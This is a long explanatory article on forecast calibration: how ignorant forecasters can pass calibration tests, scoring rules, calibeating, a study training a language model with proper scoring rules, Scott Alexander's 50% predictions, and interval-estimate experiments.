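Calibration also lets people use forecasts without studying the forecaster's habits. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes a large online retailer whose sales forecasts were uncalibrated. The purchasing team had learned to order more than the forecast. When the retailer switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the team stopped adjusting its orders this way.

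### Calibration on demand

The naive forecaster in the example was calibrated only by luck. If it had rained on 80% of days, saying 50% every day would have failed a calibration check. But in 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee being calibrated in the long run, to any desired accuracy and in any weather, by choosing forecasts partly at random.

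The guarantee holds even against an adversary who picks the weather each day, knowing the forecaster's method and the whole record so far but not the forecast that day's random draw will produce. An adversary who knew the forecast could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise. The frequency of rain on days with any given forecast would then differ from that forecast by at least 50 percentage points.

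The original proof was complicated, but Foster and Hart's 2021 paper gives a very simple method:

1. Allow only forecasts on a grid, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each one, keep track of its past error, which is the share of days on which rain followed it minus the forecast itself.
2. If any forecast on the grid has a past error of zero, announce it. Forecasts that you have never used count as having no error.
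3. Otherwise, the past error at 0% must be positive and the one at 100% must be negative, because rain can't follow fewer than 0% or more than 100% of forecasts. So somewhere on the grid there are two neighbours where the lower has a positive error and the higher a negative one.
4. Choose between those two at random, with chances that make the average past error zero.

Suppose that it has rained on 66% of the days when you said 60%, an error of +0.06, and on 67% of the days when you said 70%, an error of −0.03. You should then say 60% with probability one third and 70% with probability two thirds, because ⅓ × 0.06 = ⅔ × 0.03.

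To see what this does to the record, multiply the past error of each forecast by today's error, which is the outcome minus the forecast. If the product is positive, today's miss is in the same direction as the earlier ones and adds to them; if it is negative, it helps to cancel them.

| Today's weather | If you say 60% | If you say 70% | Average, with chances of ⅓ and ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +0.024 | −0.009 | +0.002 |
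| Dry | −0.036 | +0.021 | +0.002 |

The average is the same tiny amount whether or not it rains, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing the outcome. The remaining error comes from the ten-point gap between neighbouring forecasts, and a finer grid shrinks it. Foster and Hart prove that the expected calibration error in the long run is at most half the grid spacing, which is 5 percentage points here and half a point if you forecast in whole percentages.

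Foster and Hart call this method "backcasting", because the forecaster only tidies up the past record and doesn't look ahead. They argue that good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, and that we shouldn't be surprised when forecasters achieve it. FiveThirtyEight, a website that forecast elections and sport, gave a 10% chance on 107,962 occasions, and the event happened on 9% of them. Foster and Hart don't suggest that the site consciously used anything like their method, and they note that people also judge such forecasters by their Brier scores.

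### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

An obvious response is to use a stricter test, such as checking odd and even days separately. The naive forecaster would fail this test in the alternating weather. Foster and Vohra give a harder pattern that repeats two dry days followed by two wet ones. Someone who says 50% every day now passes on both odd and even days, but fails if we check only the days that follow two dry ones.

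A forecaster who starts out ignorant can prepare for any number of such checks. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that a suitable random method eventually passes every check that a computer program could carry out. But the forecaster may have to learn along the way. To pass the odd-and-even check in the alternating weather, the forecaster must end up saying something close to 100% and 0% in turn, which in effect means having learned the pattern.

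Sandroni also proved a more general result about tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of days, based only on the forecasts and the weather. If anyone who forecasts the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing such a test, whatever those probabilities are, then someone who knows only the rules of the test can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever the weather.

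A naive forecast of 50% is enough to pass a one-day test. If the true chance of rain is 50%, a tester who fails an expert for saying so after just one of the two outcomes, rain or a dry day, will reject the truth half the time. The tester must therefore pass a forecast of 50% whatever happens.

For longer tests, the argument comes from game theory. The forecaster plays against an opponent who chooses the weather and wants the forecaster to fail. If the opponent had to reveal a random method for choosing the weather, the forecaster could work out the true probabilities, announce them and pass 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem, it doesn't matter in games of this kind who has to reveal a method first, so the forecaster must also have a random method that does equally well without knowing the opponent's. Keeping the test secret doesn't do much to prevent this. Foster and Vohra observe that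 a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random mixture of known ones, and a mixture of good tests is also a good test.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, show how this affects someone trying to hire an expert. Alice offers Bob a contract that pays him for a theory of the weather but imposes a larger penalty if the theory fails her test. She hopes the penalty will deter charlatans. But if ignorant forecasters can pass her test, a charlatan who knows this will accept the contract, almost certain to avoid the penalty.

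They address this by requiring Bob to submit a complete theory before any weather is observed, giving the forecast that would follow every possible sequence of wet and dry days. Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that passes the true theory with probability 1, while any random method of inventing theories is certain to fail on some sequences of weather. But for any finite list of ways the weather might behave, a charlatan can still invent theories that will very probably pass under all of them. Also, no working forecaster can write down in advance what they would forecast after every possible history.

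Another approach is to assume something about the weather, which requires the tester to know something about it already. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) gives a test that ignorant forecasters can't cheat if the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2012) gives a test for theories that can be learned from data. The expert must name a date by which he will have learned enough to predict future frequencies sharply, and the tester then checks his prediction. An uninformed expert can't cheat this test, though no such test exists if any theory is allowed.

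Few real forecasters choose between 60% and 70% at random, and the guarantees can take a long record to become useful. The theorems show only that a tester who assumes nothing about the world and hears just one forecaster cannot rule out that the forecaster is a fraud, even if the forecasts are calibrated.

### The Brier score needs a rival

The Brier score does separate the forecasters in the alternating weather, because someone who sees a pattern can sort the days better. Foster and Hart's 2022 paper gives another example, in which rain usually comes in spells of exactly two days. A forecaster who knows this can pick out one group of days with a 90% chance of rain and another with a 10% chance. Each group contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the refinement score, weighted by its size, which is far below the 0.25 for a group in which it rains on half the days.

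But if each day's rain is a fair coin toss, any group of days a forecaster picks in advance will have about as many wet days as dry ones. No one can then expect a better score than the naive forecaster's 0.25.

Suppose a tester wants to set a pass mark. In the coin-toss weather, a perfect expert says 50% every day and scores 0.25, so a stricter mark would fail the expert. But a mark of 0.25 also passes the naive forecaster, who says 50% every day and scores 0.25 in any weather. The score is the same whether the weather was unpredictable or the forecaster didn't know how to predict it. Murphy's uncertainty term can't distinguish these cases either, because it depends only on how many days were wet. It is 0.25 both for the coin tosses and for the perfectly predictable alternating rain.

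The tester could search the record of daily rain for a pattern, but one-off events, such as elections and wars, may offer no sequence to search. Another forecaster's results would settle the matter. If somebody else scores close to 0 on the same days, the days were predictable and 50% was a sign of ignorance.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, turn this into a formal test that checks calibration within each combination of forecasts. In the months when one economist gives a 40% chance that unemployment will rise and another gives 30%, it can't rise both 40% and 30% of the time, so at least one of them must fail if such disagreements continue. In the alternating weather, the days on which the naive forecaster says 50% and a rival says 100% are all wet, so the rival passes and the naive forecaster fails.

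An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass this test in the long run, whatever the other forecasters predict. An ignorant rival fails unless the truth belongs to a set of possibilities that is small in a topological sense. The test is less useful if none of the forecasters knows the truth. Feinberg and Stewart describe a stricter version that two ignorant forecasters can hardly ever pass together, but experts sometimes fail it.

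*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) compares two forecasters by the probabilities they gave to what happened. After ten days of alternating rain, the forecaster who noticed the pattern has given the observed sequence a probability of 1. The naive forecaster has given it ½ multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 1,024. The logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is the difference between the forecasters' total log scores, the quantity behind Metaculus's peer score. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that a test of this type can identify the informed expert, with any desired reliability, within a fixed number of days.

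This doesn't contradict Sandroni's theorem, which is about a forecaster tested alone. An ignorant forecaster can pass that test by producing forecasts that are plausible given the weather. With an informed rival, the forecaster must also match someone who knows the true probabilities, and can't do this by randomising. But if everybody says 50%, comparing their forecasts can't show whether anyone could have done better.

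### Beating forecasters with their own record

The timid forecaster had useful knowledge but stated the wrong probabilities. Once the record is complete, we can correct them by replacing each one with how often the event happened when that probability was forecast. This removes the calibration score and leaves the refinement score unchanged. Replacing Finley's "favorable" with 28% was the same correction, also made in hindsight.

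Foster and Hart show that we can get nearly the same improvement without hindsight. Each time the original forecaster states a probability, a second forecaster announces how often it has rained so far after that same forecast. They call this "calibeating". Someone calibeating the timid forecaster would have no record to use for the first two days, and might say 50%. From the third day onwards, they would replace "75%" with 100% and "25%" with 0%. After 30 days their Brier score would be 0.017, against the timid forecaster's 0.0625, and it would continue to fall towards zero.

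The copier needs no knowledge of the weather, and the method works for any weather and any forecaster. In the long run, the copier's Brier score is lower than the original forecaster's by at least the original's calibration score. Anyone who keeps a record of a persistently miscalibrated forecaster can therefore get a better score. Copying the naive forecaster gains nothing, because those forecasts are already perfectly calibrated and don't separate wetter days from drier ones. The copier would announce the share of wet days so far, which stays close to 50%.

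These results used the Brier score, and it wasn't clear whether they depended on it. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) examine all proper scoring rules whose penalties have an upper limit, which excludes the log score. A forecaster who is calibrated by the Brier score's standard is also calibrated by all of these rules. But calibeating can depend on the rule. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts in which one does at least as well as the other's refinement score under the Brier score, but not under another standard rule, the spherical score. This happens because different rules can rank the same ways of sorting the days differently.

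The remedy is to sort the days by the original forecaster's and the copier's forecasts together, and to match the refinement score of that finer sorting. This stronger form of calibeating works for all the bounded rules at once. It matters outside scoring contests because every decision based on a forecast creates a proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is whatever the decision-maker loses. Under that rule, the calibration score is the decision-maker's regret at having taken the forecasts at face value. People who trusted the naive forecaster in the alternating weather have no such regret, because no other fixed choice would have served them better on the days when they heard "50%". They would still have done much better with a forecaster who predicted the alternation.

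### Calibration measures that reward hedging

Some common measures of calibration rate the naive forecaster as better than the expert, not just equal. The standard one, the expected calibration error, is the average absolute gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Consider 100 days on which the true chances of rain are 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 100%, an example in the style of *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025). An expert who states the true chances uses each probability only once, so the observed frequency for each is either 0 or 1, and the expert's expected error is about 0.33. Someone who says 50% every day has an expected error of only about 0.03, because close to half of the days will be wet. The expert does better on the Brier score, with an expected 0.17 against 0.25.

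Analysts usually reduce this problem by grouping nearby forecasts. But even when a forecaster uses only a few round numbers, hedging can improve the calibration score. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a forecaster who faces a block of days with a 50% chance of rain, then a block that will certainly be dry and a block that will certainly be wet. Say each block has 10 days, and 6 days in the first block turn out wet. An honest forecaster says 50% on each of those 10 days, but it rains on 60% of them. A scheming forecaster sees this and also says 50% on the first two dry days, despite knowing they will be dry. It has then rained on 6 of the 12 days with a 50% forecast, which matches the forecast exactly.

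| Forecaster | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| Says 50% on two days that are certain to be dry | 0 | 0.100 |

This is hedging in Brier's sense. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, found the same incentive in U-calibration, which measures the largest regret that anyone acting on the forecasts could have, compared with acting on the best constant forecast. A forecaster can do well on it by exaggerating uncertainty, and so may announce a 50% chance of rain when certain that it will rain.

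Qiao and Zhao also prove that no calibration measure can at once give a low error to someone who says 50% about fair coins, limit the regret of everyone who acts on the forecasts, and leave forecasters with no large gain from dishonesty. Their proposed measure groups all forecasts below a threshold, finds the threshold with the largest total error, and repeats this on random selections of days. It comes close to rewarding honesty if the true probabilities vary a little at random, as they might in practice.

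Gokul and colleagues prove a related result without requiring the measure to protect decision-makers. When forecasts are made one at a time, no measure that reliably distinguishes calibrated forecasts from uncalibrated ones can make honesty exactly optimal, because there is always some unlucky history after which a false forecast would make the record look better calibrated. When all the forecasts are due before any outcome is known, the forecaster has no such history to respond to. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) constructs a measure for that setting under which honesty is always best.

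Gokul and colleagues make the unavoidable gain from lying extremely small by ignoring calibration errors small enough to be due to chance and adding a small multiple of the Brier score. The added term penalizes the dishonest forecaster for the two false forecasts of 50%. So even people who want to measure calibration alone end up relying partly on a proper scoring rule to discourage lying.

### Language models trained on five proper rules

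All proper scoring rules give the best expected score to an honest forecast. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of rule still matters by using five of them to train a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The training set was 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events with known outcomes. The model saw only articles published before a cutoff date and answered each question eight times. Training then made answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely, and those that scored below it less likely.

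Besides the log, Brier and spherical scores, the researchers used two rules from a family that lets the designer choose which probabilities matter most. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%. They tested the five trained models on 965 new questions. The last column below shows the chance that a model gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, where guessing would score 0.5. Like the refinement score, it depends on how well the model sorts events, not on the exact probabilities.

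| Training rule | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

About 28.5% of the test events happened, so always forecasting that base rate would have scored 0.204. The untrained model beat this score by about 9%, and the best trained models beat it by about 19%. All five rules helped, and four of them cut the calibration error by roughly half or more. The ranking improved only slightly, which suggests that much of the gain came from correcting probabilities rather than from better information about the events.

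The Beta(8,8) model stayed almost as badly calibrated as the untrained one. This is consistent with the shape of its scoring rule, which is very sensitive to whether a probability falls above or below one half but barely sensitive to whether it is 5% or 15%. Forecasters still get the best expected score under that rule by reporting the probability they believe, but small departures from it barely worsen the score in the range where most of these events' probabilities lie.

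The models trained on the Brier and log scores are nearly tied on the Brier score, but they seem to have improved in different ways. Turtel and colleagues estimate how much of each model's improvement came from less bias, more information and less random noise. The Brier-trained model gained the most information, and the log-trained model had the least noise. When they repeated these two training runs with three random starting points, the small differences in overall score were unstable, but this contrast remained. They ran the other three rules only once each, on one model and one set of questions, and the Beta(8,8) model also wrote about seven times as much text per answer as the spherical one, so the ranking of the rules could easily change in another experiment.

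## Scott Alexander's 50% predictions: does the wording decide the result?

People who want to test their own judgement often check their calibration, because they can do it without a rival or a market. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has done this in public since 2014. He publishes a list of predictions at the start of each year and grades them after the year ends. The list has grown to about a hundred, and the predictions cover elections, share prices, his friends' relationships and his own weight.

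In Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions*, Alexander groups his predictions by stated probability and counts how many in each group came true. Of his 21 predictions at 70%, 15 came true, or 71%. To avoid too many small groups, he turns every prediction below 50% into its opposite, so "Bitcoin is above $10,000: 20%" becomes an 80% prediction that it won't be. This rule doesn't settle which wording to use at 50%, because the opposite of a 50% prediction is also a 50% prediction.

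The trouble became obvious with Alexander's 2015 list, which had three predictions at 50%. He predicted that Jeb Bush would lead the polls for the Republican nomination, that oil would end the year above $60 a barrel, and that he would not get any new girlfriends. All three were false, so he scored 0% where a calibrated forecaster should score about 50%. He pointed out that three predictions are very few. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss all three one time in eight.

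His readers' more basic objection was that "Bush will lead, 50%" and "Bush will not lead, 50%" are the same claim, because anyone who gives Bush a 50% chance of leading also gives him a 50% chance of not leading. If Alexander had worded all three predictions the other way, he would have scored 100%. Rewording one or two of them would have given him a score of a third or two thirds, even though his beliefs and the outcomes stayed the same.

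In 2020 only 2 of Scott Alexander's 9 predictions at 50% came true. The failures included "Fewer than 300,000 US coronavirus deaths" and "Trump is re-elected President". If he had written "at least 300,000" and "is not re-elected", 4 out of 9 would have come true, close to the half expected of 50% predictions.

Alexander accepts that 50% predictions mean nothing, but he keeps making them. In a preface that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020) reproduces, he asks readers not to complain that they are meaningless, and writes that "there are some things I'm genuinely 50-50 unsure of". His later posts invite readers to continue the yearly debate.

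### Counting both sides of every prediction

Readers suggested several fixes in early 2016, such as tossing a coin to decide the wording, replacing 50% with 50.1%, or dropping the 50% group. A more systematic proposal was to record every prediction together with its negation. For example, a forecaster who gives 70% to "a blog post will get more than 100,000 hits" also gives 30% to "no post will". If 70% proves too high, 30% proves too low by the same amount, so the error appears on both sides of 50% on the calibration curve.

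At 50%, a prediction and its negation fall in the same group. One is true and the other false, so exactly half the group comes true whatever happens. Alexander's 0 out of 3 becomes 3 out of 6. By this method, nobody can be miscalibrated at 50% on a yes-or-no question, so the 50% point provides no evidence about calibration.

The double entries don't affect the Brier score. If a forecaster says $q$ and the outcome is $y$, the negation has probability $1-q$ and outcome $1-y$, and the squared gap is the same:

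$$\big((1-q)-(1-y)\big)^2 = (q-y)^2 .$$

Alexander's full list of predictions for 2015 has a Brier score of 0.139 and a log score of −0.42. Assigning 50% to every prediction would have produced a perfect calibration record, but also the worse scores of 0.25 and −0.69 that 50% forecasts always get.

Double entry can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose someone buys a lottery ticket every week and, following Wagner's reasoning about the collider, always gives it a 50% chance of winning. After ten years of losing tickets, exactly half of the 50% claims are still true under double entry. A plain count of "I will win" would show 0 out of 520, which almost anyone would take as evidence of a problem. So the wording of a 50% prediction sometimes matters a great deal.

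A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that what you can learn from a lopsided result on 50% predictions depends on how you chose the wording. If you tossed a coin to choose it, the result reflects only the coin, and if you asked a friend, it reflects the friend's choices. But if you always predict that something will happen, rather than that it won't, a low hit rate suggests that you overestimate how often things happen, as the lottery player does.

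Alexander's record shows no such lean. Up to 2019, 30 of his 65 predictions at 50% came true. That result is about five times as likely if each prediction had a 50% chance as it is if every hit rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely. Over the next two years, another 9 of 22 came true, including 7 of 13 in Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2021 Predictions*, which barely changes the comparison.

Another option is to make forecasters pick a side. *2020 predictions*, by a forecaster who writes under the name Bucky, suggests a scale whose middle choices are 43% and 57%. Bucky sees the lack of a 50% option as an advantage because it makes people reveal which way they lean. An honest forecaster who believes 50% but says 57% worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.07², or about 0.005. But the choice also provides little information. It would take about 400 predictions to have an 80% chance of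 telling a 57% hit rate from a 50% one, and Alexander makes about ten a year at that level.

### Flipping statements to fit the curve

The coin toss shows how easily someone can fake good calibration at 50%. Take any list of statements, leave half of them alone and reverse the other half at random, then label them all 50%. If a statement has probability $p$ of being true and you reverse it with probability $f$, the chance that the resulting statement is true is

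$$p(1-f) + (1-p)f .$$

When $f$ is one half, $p$ cancels and the answer is always one half, whether the original statements were near-certainties, long shots or a mixture. The person flipping them doesn't need to know which they were.

The same trick works at other levels if you know how reliable the statements are. Suppose you have 120 statements, each with an 80% chance of being true, and want to pass them off as 70% predictions. If you reverse 20 of them at random, about 80 of the 100 you left alone will be true, and so will about 4 of the 20 you reversed. That makes 84 out of 120, or 70%. By changing how many you reverse, you can produce any hit rate from 20% to 80%. You can't go outside that range, because reversing statements at random can only lose information. To reach 90%, you would need to know more about the events.

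With near-certain statements, the range covers almost the whole curve. A forecaster who has no lottery ticket and won't buy one could predict at 66% that they won't win on Tuesday, won't win on Wednesday and *will* win on Thursday. They could then predict at 75% that they won't win on Friday, won't win on Saturday, won't win on Sunday and will win on Monday. Two of the three predictions at 66% come true, and so do three of the four at 75%. Fifty such predictions, entered with their negations, produce an excellent-looking calibration curve, though the forecaster had no doubt about any of them.

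The trick is hedging in Brier's sense, and a strictly proper scoring rule penalises it on average. The fifty predictions have an average log score of −0.37, whereas a forecaster who had honestly given each win a one-in-a-billion chance would have scored almost exactly zero. But if a relative bought that forecaster a ticket and it won, the one miss would lower their average to −0.41. In the same circumstances, a forecaster who had given each win a one-in-a-million chance would have scored −0.28, and one who had said 2% each time would have scored −0.10.

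A forecaster can also look well calibrated by accident. Another reader of the blog imagines someone giving a 70% chance to each of three predictions, that aliens won't invade next year, that the bottom club in the German football league won't win it, and that Bitcoin will pass $10 million. The first two come true and the third doesn't, so the forecaster is right 67% of the time, close to 70%, even though all three probabilities were absurd. Others replied that this matters only if Alexander is trying to show off. If he writes down what he believes in order to learn from it, they argued, he has no reason to flip any prediction, and three such errors are unlikely to cancel so neatly. That is a fair defence of calibration as private practice, but it doesn't help an outsider judge how much Alexander's forecasts are worth.

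### Why some 50% predictions are bold

The strongest defence of 50% predictions appeared in 2020 and starts by comparing two of them:

- A coin will come up heads: 50%.
- Tesla's share price at the end of 2020 will be between $512 and $514: 50%.

If both come true, only the Tesla prediction is impressive, because a forecaster who can repeatedly pick a two-dollar range with an even chance of being right knows something remarkable about the company. The stated probability and the outcome are the same in both cases, but the baseline, meaning the probability that common knowledge would suggest, is different. It is also 50% for the coin, but it might be 1% for the share price. The defence calls the distance between a forecast and its baseline the forecast's boldness.

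By this measure, 50% is not special. If a website draws a whole number from 1 to 100 at random, the probability that it falls between 15 and 94 is exactly 80%, and predicting this at 80% is no bolder than giving a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. A 10% forecast can also be bold. One of Alexander's readers recommended wording every prediction so that its probability is above 50%, because a 10% prediction is a strong claim that the thing won't happen. Another replied that giving a basketball team a 10% chance of winning the championship ten years from now is a strong claim that it *will*. The league has 30 teams, so the obvious baseline is about 3%.

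The defence therefore proposes that forecasters always state the side on which their probability is higher than the baseline. Under this rule, you would predict that Tesla will finish between $512 and $514, not that it will finish outside that range, even though you give both 50%. This stops people from flipping their statements, which makes a difference over a whole list. Suppose you make ten unrelated predictions like the one about Tesla, each with a baseline of 1%. If the baselines are right, the chance that four or more come true is about one in 500,000. If you reverse every second prediction, five are almost certainly false and five almost certainly true, so the chance that between four and six come true is over 99%. Both lists contain ten 50% predictions, and both could end with five correct. One defender of the rule offered a sceptic $2,000 for an unflipped list with between 40% and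 60% of its predictions correct.

Critics said this argument rests on a confusion between calibration and impressiveness. Someone who negates statements at random and gives every one 50% is perfectly calibrated but unimpressive. Conversely, a forecaster might be brilliant at finding evidence but count all of it four times. When the evidence favours an event by 2 to 1, this person raises the ratio to the fourth power, gets 16 to 1, and announces 94% instead of 67%. Their forecasts are badly miscalibrated but still informative, like those of the timid forecaster in the alternating weather.

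The critics are right that these are separate qualities, but the reply was that calibration at 50% can still be tested if the wording is fixed. Suppose a forecaster gets 200 statements, each with a baseline, and must follow the rule. If only 10% of their 50% predictions come true, they have been departing from common wisdom with too much confidence. Double entry would have erased this finding about calibration.

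Another correct objection is that rewording a prediction can't change how bold it is. Once the word "only" draws attention to the number, "There is only a 50% chance that Tesla will finish *outside* $512 to $514" sounds as startling as a 50% chance that it will finish inside that range. The wording matters only when someone counts how many statements came true, so a score that doesn't depend on that count would be better.

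### A score that ignores the wording

The log score provides one. Take the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, divide it by the probability the baseline gave to the same thing, and take the logarithm:

$$\text{relative log score} = \ln\frac{\text{forecaster's probability of what happened}}{\text{baseline's probability of what happened}} .$$

If Tesla finishes inside the range, the forecaster's probability for that outcome was 50% and the baseline's was 1%, so the score is ln(0.50/0.01), or about 3.91. If Tesla finishes outside, the probabilities were 50% and 99%, so the score is ln(0.50/0.99), or about −0.68. The formula uses only the probabilities assigned to the actual outcome, so the wording of the prediction doesn't change either score.

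Here is what a forecast of 50% earns against different baselines:

| Baseline | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +3.91 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +1.61 | −0.59 |
| 30% | +0.51 | −0.34 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.59 | +1.61 |

The fourth row is the only one where the outcome makes no difference. A forecast adds no information when it matches the baseline, such as a 50% forecast with a 50% baseline or, as with the random number, an 80% forecast with an 80% baseline.

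The score also deters people from making bold claims for effect. If the true chance of the Tesla prediction is 1%, saying 50% loses 0.64 points on average. But against a baseline of 1%, forecasts of 50% break even if about 15% of the events happen. Someone who made ten predictions like this and got two right would gain 7.8 points on those and lose 5.5 on the other eight. They would have beaten common wisdom despite being badly overconfident, which is the combination the critics had in mind.

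Dividing by the baseline preserves the incentive to be honest, because it only subtracts the baseline's log score, which the forecaster's report can't change. Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009), in *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation*, note that ordinary scoring rules measure forecasts against a default baseline, and construct families of strictly proper rules that let the user choose another one.

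In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Alexander graded his own 2020 coronavirus predictions with a log score on which 50% always earns zero. He also graded forecasts of the same events by Bucky and by Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional trader. There were 20 questions, and a perfect score was about 14. Alexander and Bucky both finished below zero, so they would have done better by saying 50% every time. Mowshowitz finished barely above zero, and only after Alexander changed his ruling on whether people widely considered New York the worst-hit American city. Many of the lost points came from a few confident mistakes. For instance, all three gave at least an 80% chance that the result of the presidential election would be clear within a day.

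On that scale, Alexander's own 50% predictions can't gain or lose anything. They look different with Bucky's probabilities as the baseline. Bucky had deleted Alexander's numbers before working through the list, and gave different answers on these four questions:

| Prediction | Alexander | Bucky | Came true? | Alexander's score relative to Bucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 300,000 US coronavirus deaths | 50% | 60% | No | +0.22 |
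| A vaccine approved and given to 10,000 people | 50% | 40% | Yes | +0.22 |
| General consensus that the US overreacted in April | 50% | 60% | No | +0.22 |
| Trump re-elected | 50% | 60% | No | +0.22 |

(They also differed on whether the Republicans would keep the Senate, which depended on run-off elections held the following January.)

Alexander gave what happened a higher probability than Bucky did in all four cases, and beat Bucky's score by ln(0.5/0.4) each time. On a calibration chart the four predictions still look like a failure, because only one came true as worded. Four small gains could easily be luck, and three of the events were connected with the pandemic. But each forecast could have scored worse than Bucky's and didn't, which is enough to show that they had content. *2020 predictions* says that having another source to compare with allows 50% predictions to be meaningful.

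### Who sets the baseline?

Under the relative log score, the wording of a 50% prediction should make no difference, but the rule doesn't specify where the baseline comes from. The 1% for Tesla was a guess. If the right figure was 2%, a correct forecast of 50% would have scored 3.2 instead of 3.9, because each halving of the baseline adds 0.69 to the score for a hit. An options trader could have made a better estimate than either.

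Forecasters shouldn't set their own baselines, since they could make any forecast look bold by pretending that everyone else thought the event impossible. Setting a fair baseline afterwards is also hard for anyone. By 2021 it may have seemed obvious that a vaccine would arrive in time, and a critic could sincerely claim that everybody had expected it. To avoid these problems, Bucky published numbers before the outcomes were known and without looking at Alexander's, which proved much harder than expected. After seeing Alexander's probabilities, Bucky wanted to move towards them on five questions, so even an honest baseline depends on what its author has just read.

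Alexander's readers disagree about how good the baseline should be. One wanted to compare him with a minimal-effort predictor, which would give each of the 32 teams in American football a 1 in 32 chance of winning the Super Bowl. That works for sports leagues, but it is much less clear how such a predictor would forecast a president's approval rating. Another reader suggested asking the blog's audience for their probabilities first. For 2021, Alexander reported that Mowshowitz, who had seen his numbers, beat him and that prediction markets beat them both. None of these sources is much help with some other items on his lists, such as whether he will go on three dates with somebody new.

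A forecaster who answers 50% on every question can be easy or hard to beat. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* calculated that this strategy would have landed in the eleventh percentile of a 2022 forecasting contest with 508 entrants. In the following year's contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023*, it would have slightly beaten someone who got the mean score on every question. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a few confident mistakes drag down the mean under a log score, making it easier to beat than most of the entrants. But they make it risky to judge a forecaster only by the gap between their score and the score for answering 50% throughout.

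Researchers in other fields who choose baselines by formula have the same difficulty. *Mind the Baseline* tried ten kinds of baseline model on forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza and found that the choice of baseline greatly affected how good the forecasts looked.

Forecasting platforms usually score participants against each other. Metaculus long scored its tournaments with the relative log score, using the community's median forecast as the baseline. If the median was 40%, you said 80%, and the event happened, you earned ln 2, or about 0.69. In late 2023 the site began replacing this with the peer score.

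Alexander's yearly exercise has since moved to Metaculus. Readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, suggested the questions for the *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*. The forecasts standing on 17 January determined the ranking and how a $10,000 prize pool was divided.

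## Ranges wide enough to contain any answer: the Yaniv and Foster experiments

Calibration exercises often ask for ranges as well as probabilities. A quiz from the book *Software Estimation*, which the blog post *How Good an Estimator Are You?* reproduces, has ten questions about quantities such as the latitude of Shanghai and the surface temperature of the sun. For each, you write a low and a high estimate so that your range has a 90% chance of including the correct value. If you are well calibrated, about nine of your ten ranges will contain the correct value. Statisticians call the share of ranges that contain the truth their coverage.

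Almost everyone does badly. According to the second part of *How Good an Estimator Are You?*, the average score is 2.8 out of 10, only 2% of people get 8 or more, and nobody has got all 10. People who got 7 or 8 typically explained they had made their ranges too wide.

You can get exactly nine out of ten questions right without knowing anything, by answering nine with "between minus infinity and infinity" and the other with a range that can't be right, such as temperatures below absolute zero. A reply under the blog post *the case for overconfidence is overstated* notes that this is the best strategy if researchers reward people for having 90% of their ranges contain the truth.

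*HappyMap* (2023) gives a formal version of the trick, in which the range is the whole number line in 90% of cases and a single point in the rest. These ranges have the right coverage on average but fail a stricter requirement the paper calls calibrated coverage, which checks each kind of range separately. The unlimited ranges always contain the answer and the points almost never do, so neither kind is right 90% of the time.

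Even without any cheating, ranges can have excellent coverage and give very little information. In an example from *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (2026), a model predicted the gap between groups in 100 test cohorts, and 98 of its ranges contained the true gap. But each range was about 0.94 wide, which was large compared with the gaps, so the ranges gave almost no indication of whether a gap was close to zero.

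### What listeners want from a range

In the 1990s, Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster studied how people trade accuracy against informativeness. In *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (1990), they observed that a forecast of US inflation between 1% and 55% is very likely to be true but seems uninformative. They asked people to imagine being a senator who had requested quick estimates from two aides and later learned the truth. In one example, one aide estimated federal education spending in 1987 at $20 to $40 billion and the other at $18 to $20 billion, and the actual figure was $22.5 billion. People then said which aide they would rather consult in future.

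Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, reported three studies in which participants ranked estimates in order of preference. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw the ranges 140–150 and 50–300, and were told that the correct answer was 159. Although only the wide range contained 159, 90% preferred the narrow one.

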